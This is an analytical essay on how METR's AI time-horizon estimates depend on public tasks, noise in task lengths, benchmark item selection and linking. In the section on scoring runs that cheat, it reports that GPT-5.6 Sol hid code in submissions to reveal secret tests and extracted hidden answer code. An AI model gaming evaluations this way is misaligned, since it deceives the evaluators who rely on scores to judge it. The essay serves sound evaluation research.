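METR keeps most tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but the instructions and solutions for 34 are public: one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. Excluding these 34 tasks moves most models' 50% horizons up or down by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon falls 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

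RE-Bench accounts for nearly all of the difference. On four of its five problems, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6 reached 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% on the same four. METR assigns each of these problems a length of eight hours, so they are among the few long tasks that determine where the curve crosses 50%.

Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. The model also did well on other problems that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making a program or a model perform better. METR therefore suspects that the high scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

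The private-only comparison is a weak test of whether a model has trained on the tasks, because it also removes all of RE-Bench. A model that is just good at RE-Bench problems would show the same drop. Comparing public with private tasks inside HCAST would be more informative. Whichever explanation is right, readers shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 7 and 12 hours when estimating how long a typical software task Opus 4.6 can complete.

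### Noise in the task lengths

Task lengths are approximate. Using tasks with several successful attempts, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but long tasks are more likely to have only a researcher's estimate.

Even if estimated task lengths are as likely to be too high as too low, the longest estimates will mostly be too high. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that truly take four hours and six that truly take 16 hours. About 10% of the estimates will be more than four times too high, so two of the four-hour tasks will be listed at 16 hours or more. About half of the 16-hour tasks, or three, will be listed there too. If a model solves 75% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks, it will solve about 54% of those five. It will seem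 to have a horizon above 16 hours, although it fails 60% of the tasks that really take that long.

The other three 16-hour tasks are listed with shorter lengths, so failures on them make the model look worse at short tasks than it is. These failures flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

A simple check for overestimated task lengths is to cap them. METR thinks several tasks really do take eight hours or more, so it reduced every longer length to eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks can't explain the long horizons. The cap doesn't correct errors on shorter tasks, such as a two-hour task listed as six hours.

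METR also used simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX. Nobody can take the existing noise out of the lengths, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. METR multiplied the lengths by random factors, made 200 noisy copies of the data at each noise level and refitted the horizon each time. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the noise already present. METR summarised the results with the curve

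$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{k\lambda}$$

The total noise is $1+\lambda$ times the original, so $\lambda = -1$ stands for data without noise, and the corrected horizon is $h(0)\,e^{-k}$. For Opus 4.6, this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the standard estimate. This implies that $k$ is about 0.45, so doubling the noise raises the horizon by 56% on average.

The correction is very uncertain. Among the simulated copies with roughly twice the original noise, 95% had horizons between 0% and 150% higher than the original, so METR can't rule out a true correction of anywhere from zero to 60% for leading models. The method also assumes that the trend seen when adding noise continues when removing it, which no data can confirm, and that METR has estimated the amount and form of the noise correctly.

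The table shows the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under three kinds of curve. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats task failure as the equivalent of death. Values marked "about" are calculated from the rounded percentages in METR's study.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |
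| Logistic, shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | about 5 h 45 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | about 7 h 25 min | 5 h 13 min |

Removing the noise brings the three curves much closer together but hardly changes the shared-slope estimate, probably because noisy lengths can't flatten one model's curve when all models must have the same slope. METR says that reasonable choices generally leave the result inside the published interval. That is true of each choice separately, but the estimate in the last column is right at the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours.

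SIMEX barely changed the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5. Noise in the task lengths therefore seems to inflate mainly the newest models' horizons, which would make a trend through all the models look too steep. Counting only successful human attempts has the opposite effect on long tasks, because it makes their lengths too short. Nobody has measured the two effects together.

### Scoring runs that cheat

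A model can also reach the required result by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. Software and human reviewers check for cheating, and METR normally counts runs that involve it as failures.

In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

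| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a far larger difference than any choice of curve produced for Opus 4.6. The flat slope again explains much of it. With $\beta$ = 0.6, a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to a 36% success rate on 30-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours corresponds to a 79% success rate. Reclassifying the runs on a few long tasks can change the success rate by that much, and the suite has no even longer tasks on which the model might fail.

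Each treatment also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the horizon if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with finding flaws in the test. Excluding the runs removes likely failures and overestimates the horizon if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. This exclusion also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

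METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the horizon may depend on how firmly a task forbids shortcuts.

### Longer tasks since November 2026

METR has since extended its measurements, publishing the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

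Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in the earlier suite, so only a suite with longer tasks could support this figure. The figure is also rounded and second-hand, and comparing it with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would require running both models on the same tasks.

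It is also unclear whether human time still tracks difficulty on the open-ended tasks, whose answers no program can check. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

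## How the choice of items bends a trend

Like most benchmark developers, METR mainly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, so its tasks are not a random sample of software work. METR acknowledges that this could cause selection bias. The effect on a trend depends on why each item was included. All numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

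Suppose that item $i$ of the target population enters the set with probability $\pi_i$, and that evaluators then score the models in fresh runs. The set's average for model M is $E[\pi\,p_M]/E[\pi]$, where $p_M$ is M's success rate on an item. It differs from M's average over the whole population by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p_M,\ \pi)}{\bar\pi}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of entering. For the gain from an older model A to a newer model B, the error is

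$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p_B-p_A,\ \pi)}{\bar\pi}$$

A test set can therefore be much too hard and still give the right gain in percentage points, as long as an item's chance of being included is unrelated to how much models improve on it. Neither formula includes the number of runs.

### Keeping the items that a model failed

Suppose benchmark builders have 1,000 candidate items. Model A has a 90% chance of solving each item in one half and a 30% chance in the other, so its average is 60%. They run A once on every item and keep only the items it fails, about 50 from the easier half and 350 from the harder half. A's recorded score on these 400 items is zero. If they run A on the 400 items again, it solves about 45 of the 50 and 105 of the 350, or 37.5% of the set, although A hasn't changed.

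This rise is regression to the mean. A failed some of the items through bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. For a model with average success rate $\mu$ and intraclass correlation $\rho$, the expected score in a fresh run on the items it failed once is

$$\mu\,(1-\rho)$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.375. If A always solved some items and never solved the others, $\rho$ would be 1 and the fresh run would again give zero. If all items were equally hard for A, $\rho$ would be 0 and the fresh run would give 60%, so the filter would have had no effect on the score. If $\rho$ were 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues measured for coding problems, the fresh run would give about 16%.

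If a newer model B has success rates of 95% and 40% on the two halves, its true gain over A on the full pool is 7.5 points. On the kept items B scores 46.9%, which is 9.4 points above A's fresh run but 46.9 points above A's recorded score of zero. An analyst who uses the recorded score overstates progress by a factor of about six.

The 9.4-point gain is also too large, because most of the kept items come from the harder half, where B gained 10 points, compared with 5 on the easier half. On a logit scale, the same filter understates the gain. B gained 0.75 logits on the easier items and 0.44 on the harder ones, so the average gain per item is 0.59 logits in the full pool and 0.48 in the kept set.

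### Which model does the filtering

So far, the same items have been hard for both A and B. Real models differ in which items are hard for them, so suppose instead that 50 of the items that are easier for A are harder for B, and 50 of those that are harder for A are easier for B. The two models' success rates then correlate at 0.8 across items. The table shows B's gain over A in percentage points.

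| Items kept and runs scored | Same items hard for both | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A's failures, fresh runs | 9.4 | 13.5 |
| A's failures, with A's recorded zero | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| B's failures, fresh runs | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| B's failures, with B's recorded zero | −34.6 | −39.7 |

When models have quirks, filtering with the older model makes progress look too fast, and filtering with the newer model makes it look too slow. If builders also keep the newer model's recorded zero, a better model seems far worse than its predecessor.

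Scoring A on fresh runs removes the recorded zero. Extra runs before filtering can also reduce the effect of luck, but this depends on how the builders use them. If they keep only the items that A failed in all five runs, its recorded score is still zero, while its fresh score would be 30%. If they instead run A ten times and keep the items it solved at most five times, its recorded score is 28.4% and its fresh score is 30.1%, so little regression remains.

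Using more runs does not remove the quirks, however. With the ten-run filter and a correlation of 0.8, B's gain in fresh runs is about 15.5 points, even further from the true 7.5 than with the one-run filter. With more runs, the filter identifies A's real weaknesses more accurately, so it keeps more of the items that A is really weak on.

Models' quirks seem to change a great deal between versions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of successive small models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro items, with ten runs per item. Items that the older model rarely solved mostly improved and items that it usually solved mostly got worse, which Cacioli attributes partly to regression toward the middle. The ten-run averages had reliabilities of about 0.97 or higher, so luck in individual runs can explain only a small part of this. Keeping only the items that the older model failed would therefore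 have favoured the newer one, even in fresh runs. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), an early training gain on an exam made of a model's failures largely disappeared on a fresh exam.

Benchmark builders can filter questions using several models at once. *ActuBench* (2026), a benchmark of actuarial reasoning, keeps the 100 of 200 multiple-choice questions on which the evaluated models collectively did worst, and describes this as standard practice in benchmark design. Filtering on a group's results spreads the bias over its members, which makes comparisons within the group fairer. But the filtering doesn't use results from the next model to appear, so that model's first score can look like an unusually large step forward.

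### Faulty items and matched sets

Every model fails an item whose answer key is wrong, so keeping only the items that a model failed raises the share of faulty ones. If 30 of the 1,000 candidates are faulty, model A fails all 30 and about 388 of the rest. Keeping only these failures raises the faulty share from 3% to 7% and lowers the highest achievable score from 97% to 93%. Filtering again on model B's failures raises the faulty share to 13%. Later models then approach a ceiling of 87%, and an analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% will understate their progress.

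Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, saw signs of this when they filtered four language datasets with 18 models. In the two datasets with several annotators per item, stronger filter models left more items on which the annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether those items were mislabelled, ambiguous or just hard.

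Selecting items using noisy results can also mislead people trying to build a new test set exactly as hard as an old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain this with two piles of coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will show ten heads and seem to match the first pile, a mistake that only new flips can reveal.

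Items behave in the same way. Suppose builders estimate how easy each candidate item is from $n$ noisy readings, such as runs of a reference model, and choose candidates whose readings match those of the old set. By Bayes' rule, the probable true value behind a reading depends on where the item came from:

$$P(s\mid\hat s)\ \propto\ P(s)\,P(\hat s\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the item's true success rate, $\hat s$ is the reading and $P(s)$ is the distribution of true rates in the pool. If the candidates are generally harder than the old items, a candidate with a reading of 75% is more likely than an old item with the same reading to be a harder item whose reading came out high by chance.

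Engstrom and colleagues work out a simple case in which the candidates' true rates follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the old set's rates follow one with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$. After matching, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the new set has the old set's distribution, where $n$ is the number of readings, and the rest has the candidate pool's distribution. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten readings, 29% of the new set is distributed like the pool, so the new set's average true rate is 57%, compared with 60% for the old set and 50% for the pool.

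Extra readings reduce the unmatched share, which falls to 9% with 40 of them but never reaches zero. If an analyst treats the two sets as equally hard, models that took only the new one look about three points worse than they should, so the trend is too flat. If the candidates are easier than the old items, the trend is too steep. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this kind of bias explains most of an 11.7-point drop in scores on a replica of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark.

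### Unequal progress across domains

A trend can also be wrong when every individual item is sound and the builders ignored the models' results. Suppose ability in coding rises by 1.0 logit a year and ability in all other work by 0.4. An index that gives coding a weight of $w$ rises by

$$1.0\,w+0.4\,(1-w)$$

logits a year. If coding makes up 30% of the target population, the correct rate is 0.58. If it makes up 80% of the item set, the index rises by 0.88 a year, or about half as fast again. The error is the difference in weight multiplied by the difference in growth, here 0.5 × 0.6. With coding at only 10% of the set, the index would rise by 0.46 and understate the trend.

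Adding more runs, or more items in the same proportions, would not change these figures. Refitting an index on random subsets of its benchmarks is a weak check, because most subsets have roughly the same mix as the full set. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. The fairly narrow range of yearly gains across their random subsets is therefore weak evidence on whether that lean matters.

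A difference in level between domains is less of a problem than a difference in growth. According to METR, models have similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use. If that ratio stayed constant, the doubling time would be the same in all three. But if a suite switched from software to visual tasks halfway through the period, the measured horizon would drop by five to seven doublings at once.

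The mix of items can also drift slowly. If coding's share of the items grows from 30% to 80% over several years, and analysts link each year's set to the previous one, the measured growth rate climbs from 0.58 to 0.88 logits a year. This looks like an acceleration even though progress has not sped up in either domain.

Keeping the items fixed doesn't fully prevent this kind of error, because an item's influence on a fitted ability depends on how informative it is. For example, a test might have equal numbers of coding and other items, all with a slope of 1. A model starts with ability 0 in both domains and solves 50% of the coding items and 5% of the others. Its coding ability then rises by 1.0 logit a year and its other ability by 0.4, for an equally weighted average of 0.70. If an analyst fits one ability to the total score and holds the difficulties fixed, the estimated yearly gains over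 four years are 0.83, 0.60, 0.38 and 0.29 logits.

In the first year most of the information comes from coding, so the fit mainly reflects the faster domain. By the fourth year the model solves nearly all the coding items, while most of the other items are still too hard. Few new successes come from either group, and the fitted gain is smaller than the true gain in the slower domain. This false slowdown comes from assuming a single ability, so extra runs would again only make it look more certain.

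### Items clustered at one difficulty

Builders want a test that separates the best current models, or those expected soon, so they tend to choose items of similar difficulty. Suppose ability starts at 0 and rises by exactly 1 logit a year. One item set has all its difficulties at 4, and another has difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 10. The expected scores are:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
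|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items at difficulty 4 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Difficulties spread from −2 to 10 | 18% | 25% | 33% | 42% | 50% | 58% | 67% | 75% | 82% |

On the spread set, the score rises by about 8 points every year. On the clustered set, it rises by 3 points in the first year, 23 in the fourth and fifth, and 3 again in the eighth. Someone who looked only at the second half of the clustered series would conclude that progress was stalling.

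For items with a slope of 1, a score rises at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar p}{dt}=g\cdot\overline{p(1-p)}$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth in logits and the bar denotes an average over items. The last factor is the average information per run from earlier. A clustered set gives high information for a short time, as models pass the cluster, and little before or after. The raw score therefore overstates the pace near the cluster and understates it elsewhere. Unlimited runs would only reproduce the same S-shaped curve more exactly.

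Item response theory removes this distortion, because the logit of each score on the clustered set equals ability minus 4. The logits run from −4 to 4 in equal steps, so the fitted trend is straight. The spread set gives the same abilities, as the invariance property implies. This works only if a single ability explains the results and the assumed curve is correct.

Some small errors in the curve greatly distort the measured trend. If 5% of the clustered items have wrong answer keys and the analyst assumes a ceiling of 100%, the measured gain in the last year is 0.38 logits instead of 1, which looks like a slowdown. If the items are four-option questions and the analyst ignores guessing, the measured gain in the first year is only 0.11 logits, which makes later progress look like an acceleration.

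Even with the right curve, estimates far from the cluster are imprecise. More runs help by reducing the random variation in each score, but they can't remove the effect of a model being unusually good or bad at those particular items.

Logits also magnify small changes near zero. A rise from 1% to 2% is 0.7 logits, or more than eight months of progress in this example. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a very hard set of academic questions, notes that models sometimes guess the right answer and that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

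### Linking through the model that filtered the new set

Once a benchmark saturates, builders may make a harder one by filtering items against the best current model, A. If analysts then use A's scores on both benchmarks to link them, the filter also distorts the estimated gap in difficulty. In the earlier example of items that A failed once, A scores 37.5% in fresh runs, while an equally able model whose success rates correlate with A's at only 0.8 scores 42%.

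Linking the new set through A alone makes it look 0.19 logits harder than it is for other models of the same ability, so every later model scored only on the new set is rated 0.19 logits too high. With the ten-run filter described above, the excess is 0.27 logits. If the analyst uses A's recorded score of zero, no finite difficulty fits the data, and the result depends on the prior or penalty used in the fit. Phang and colleagues advise against using a filter model to measure the difficulty of the set it filtered.

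Later links can add to the error. Suppose builders replace the benchmark every year and each time filter against the model that provides the link. An ability that rises by 1 logit a year then appears to rise by 1.19, and after five links the series is 0.94 logits too high. This error grows in proportion to the number of links, whereas random linking errors grow with its square root. The trend is too steep but straight if builders filter in the same way throughout, and it bends upwards if they start filtering halfway through.

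Other shared models can dilute the error. If $n$ models connect the two sets with equal weight, and the builders filtered against one of them, the excess is about

$$\delta\cdot\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}$$

where $\delta$ is the excess for the filter model alone and $c$ is the correlation between its quirks and those of the other linking models. With $\delta$ = 0.19 and four models, it drops to 0.05 logits if the quirks are unrelated, but only to 0.12 if they correlate at 0.5. Further models could never bring it below 0.09 in that case. Quirks shared by all models, including later ones, don't count here, because they are part of the items' difficulty.

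Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often. Four leading models from one company may therefore reduce the error much less than four unrelated ones.

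*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. By robust measures, the models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, though it was no stronger within model families than between them. This is weaker evidence about linking, since errors that all models share may only reflect hard questions.

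Dilution also requires models that both benchmarks can measure. Good linking models therefore tend to come from the short period when models could solve some of the new benchmark's items but hadn't yet saturated the old one. Benchmark builders are also most likely to have used these models to filter items.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that when test sets are linked through shared items, those items need to keep their properties only in aggregate, not individually. The same reasoning applies to shared models, whose quirks can cancel if they go in different directions. But a filter pushes the scores of all the models used in it the same way, so those shifts can't cancel. The paper also warns that treating linking error as independent of other errors misstates the uncertainty of later comparisons.

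Some ways of choosing items reverse the direction of the linking error. For example, builders may check their answer keys by keeping only items that A solved. In fresh runs, A would then score 75%, and the equally able model with different quirks would score 72%. The new set would look 0.15 logits easier than it is, so later models would be rated 0.15 logits too low. Repeating the practice at every link would flatten the trend.

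## Evidence of selection in real item sets

A study can show that item selection changes a trend only if it measures progress on more than one item set. Most published studies compare models at a single point in time, so they show that the choice of items affects scores or rankings, but not whether it affects trends. The two main exceptions are both from METR. One compares growth rates across kinds of work, and the other revises METR's own task suite.

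### How builders choose tasks

METR builds tasks that current models can't yet do, which makes its suite harder than a random sample of software work. But it also needs tasks that can be scored automatically, which makes the suite easier for models. METR points out that developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade, by rewarding correct results, and that they do this extensively. Scores on gradable tasks therefore tend to overstate how well a model does real work. METR considers this bias hard to avoid completely, because it would need more realistic training tasks than the AI companies have.

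Models seem to perform better on clean, gradable tasks. In its original study, METR found that they did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

These findings concern levels, and they would affect the doubling time only if the gap between gradable tasks and real work changed, for example because companies train increasingly on gradable tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves open whether benchmarks differ from real work by a constant factor or in their rate of improvement.

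A 2021 experiment by Phang and colleagues directly shows the effect of filtering, though on models far weaker than today's. They used AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the items. If enough classifiers predict an item's label correctly, AFLite discards the item as easy for that model. The researchers filtered the items using each of their 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

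Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. None scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model, when guessing would give about 33%.

The ranking also changed with the choice of filter model. Some of this was probably noise, because filtering left the MNLI scores within a range of about ten points, where a few items can change a model's place. But nearly every model fell in the ranking on the set it had filtered, usually by several places, and none rose.

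Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in ANLI, a benchmark for which people wrote items that a particular model got wrong, RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. On the items from those rounds, most other models scored near chance and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it.

The study measured levels and rankings but didn't fit a trend. Its result supports one assumption behind the earlier calculations, that filtering hurts the model used as the filter more than other models of similar strength. It doesn't establish how large the effect is for current models, or for benchmarks whose builders filter with several models at once.

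### Which tasks count towards the average

Benchmark builders also decide which tasks to combine. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, averages scores on eight tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recomputed the averages of about 55 models for different combinations of these tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

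This result is weak evidence about a trend over several years. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, with changes such as a different activation function (a small component of the network), so minor differences could easily reorder them. Two models released five years apart would probably rank the same way on any four tasks. The size of the gap between them could still depend on the tasks, but the study didn't measure that.

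METR's comparison across domains is more relevant because it estimates growth rates. It used nine existing benchmarks for which METR could estimate how long the tasks take people and find public scores for many leading models. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the 50% horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons in computer use were far shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving system, which METR analysed by a different method, improved more slowly, with one doubling about every 20 months.

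With a growth gap this large, the measured trend depends heavily on the mix of tasks. On a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, horizons doubled about every three months. Suppose an index averaged the logarithms of the horizons from this benchmark and the driving data. With equal weights, the index would double every 5.2 months. With 80% of the weight on mathematics, it would double every 3.6 months, and with 80% on driving, every 9.4 months.

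The individual growth rates are rough. Where only an overall score was public, METR had to assume a slope of 0.6 for the curve that relates success to task length. On LiveCodeBench the true slope is much steeper, so assuming 0.6 made the horizons for high scores too long and overstated the growth.

Missing models caused a similar problem, because later growth looks too fast when a series starts with a weak model, even if every item is sound. A rougher estimate from other AIME data gave faster growth than the mock contest did, probably because the other data lacked models from early 2024. The LiveCodeBench leaderboard starts with Claude 3 Haiku, although the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better.

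The nine benchmarks are a selected group. METR excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if task length barely predicted success on them. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a drop too small to support a meaningful horizon. The comparison also includes almost nothing from management or nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

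METR thinks it plausible that people build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress within months. If so, an index that combines existing benchmarks will rise faster than performance across all work. Self-driving was the only series in the comparison that didn't come from a benchmark, and it improved most slowly. That is consistent with this kind of selection, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case and driving differs from office work in many other ways.

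### The enlargement of METR's suite

In January 2026 METR changed its tasks and recalculated the trend, so the two item sets can be compared directly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the description or human time estimate of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

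| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the change because METR didn't run the new tasks on GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It used those models' old horizons in both series, so the earliest points of the trend couldn't differ.

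The old suite already showed a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads too much into the last row when it takes the update as confirmation that progress had sped up since then. In doublings per year, the rates are about 1.9 for the full series, 3.4 since 2024 on the old tasks, and 4.1 since 2024 on the new ones. About two thirds of the increase from 1.9 to 4.1 comes from looking at a more recent period, and the rest from the new version of the measurement.

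New tasks weren't the only difference between the versions. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, so the two trends rest on slightly different sets of models. To separate the effect of tasks from the effect of models, we can use the seven models for which METR lists both horizons:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
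| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The old models' horizons fell and the recent models' horizons rose. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these seven horizons against release date gives a doubling time of about 174 days on the old suite and 138 on the new one. That is a drop of about a fifth, the same as in METR's own figures since 2023. Because this comparison uses the same models on both suites, the change in the set of models can't be the main reason for the faster trend.

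METR also replaced the software that runs the evaluations, and tested the effect of this change separately. On the old tasks, the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, the software made little difference. GPT-4o's horizon went from 6 minutes to 5 with the new software, and o3's from 116 to 119. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes and attributes most of them to the tasks and to random variation between runs. METR still used the old software for its new estimate of the March 2023 GPT-4, so the switch can't explain that model's 35% drop.

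METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. METR added, removed and repaired tasks all at once, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. Repairs alone could have steepened the trend. A scoring error that rejects correct solutions mostly penalises models that can solve the task, so fixing it helps recent models more than old ones.

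The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance because, as METR notes, the interval shows how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap heavily. About two thirds of the tasks in the new suite (155 of 228) were also in the old one, although METR had revised some of them.

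The update is good evidence that a reasonable change of items can alter a measured trend by about a fifth. It doesn't show which version is biased, or by how much, because nobody knows the doubling time for the whole target population. METR believes the new suite is better overall. But the suite was already close to saturation a month later, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to plan for longer tasks, which would change the suite's composition again.

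### Tasks that users choose

Every model gets the same tasks on a fixed benchmark, but in everyday use people choose which tasks to give a model, and their choices depend on what they think it can do. Anthropic (2026) estimated a time horizon from tasks that users had chosen in its January 2026 *Economic Index* report, using anonymised transcripts from November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic then averaged the results for each type of work task in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and fitted a straight line to success against human time.

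METR's suite gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 50% horizon of about two hours. Anthropic's line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours for the API, which companies use to call the model from their own software. For the chat service Claude.ai, the line would cross 50% at about 19 hours if extrapolated.

Part of the gap may come from selection. If users avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, the success rate on the tasks they submit overstates what the model could do across all tasks. Anthropic expects such selection on both services, with API customers choosing tasks that suit automation and Claude.ai users choosing tasks that benefit from several rounds of work.

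The figures differ for other reasons too. A person on Claude.ai can split a long task into steps and correct mistakes, while METR's models work alone. The API data contain only single exchanges, so their figure of 3.5 hours is the fairer comparison. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas the transcripts cover many occupations.

Even the difference between 2 and 3.5 hours may not be real. On the API, the success rate fell only from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. When the success rate falls this slowly with task length, a small error in it changes the estimated horizon a lot. If Claude had overestimated the API success rate by five percentage points, the corrected horizon would be about two hours, the same as METR's. The success rate on Claude.ai falls even more slowly, so the 19-hour estimate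 is even more sensitive to such errors.

All three horizons describe one model at one time, so comparing them shows a difference in level. Tracking user-chosen tasks over several years would raise a further problem, because users may bring harder tasks as models improve. Anthropic warns that such data might therefore show no improvement even when a new model is better. Suppose a new model gains one logit of ability and users respond with tasks that are one logit harder. The success rate stays the same, and so does the horizon, unless the extra difficulty also raises the estimated human time.

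When users choose the tasks, the selection adjusts to every new model. A benchmark filtered once, by contrast, keeps its items, so analysts can at least run later models on the same set. To compare models on user-chosen tasks, they would have to measure how the difficulty of the requests changed, independently of whether the model succeeded.

### Results that developers publish

Developers who publish only their better results make their models look stronger than they are. *GardenBench (2026)*, which proposes a daily evaluation of language models, describes this practice as common and adds that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers reported. Both claims rest on earlier studies, and neither by itself shows how much a trend would change.

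Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboard data, then added benchmarks from other sources. Their finding that nearly half of the final 60 were highly saturated therefore describes well-known benchmarks with current results. It may not hold for all benchmarks, particularly new ones, which tended to be less saturated and have had little time to appear in five reports.

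*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models (2026)* uses a similar rule. It takes the benchmark tables from five 2026 release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and keeps the benchmarks that at least two reports cited. Its researchers assume that a benchmark chosen independently by several developers is important evidence of capability. This rule is a sensible way to find influential benchmarks, but not representative ones. Developers may all choose a benchmark because customers expect it, or because it tests skills that they are all training.

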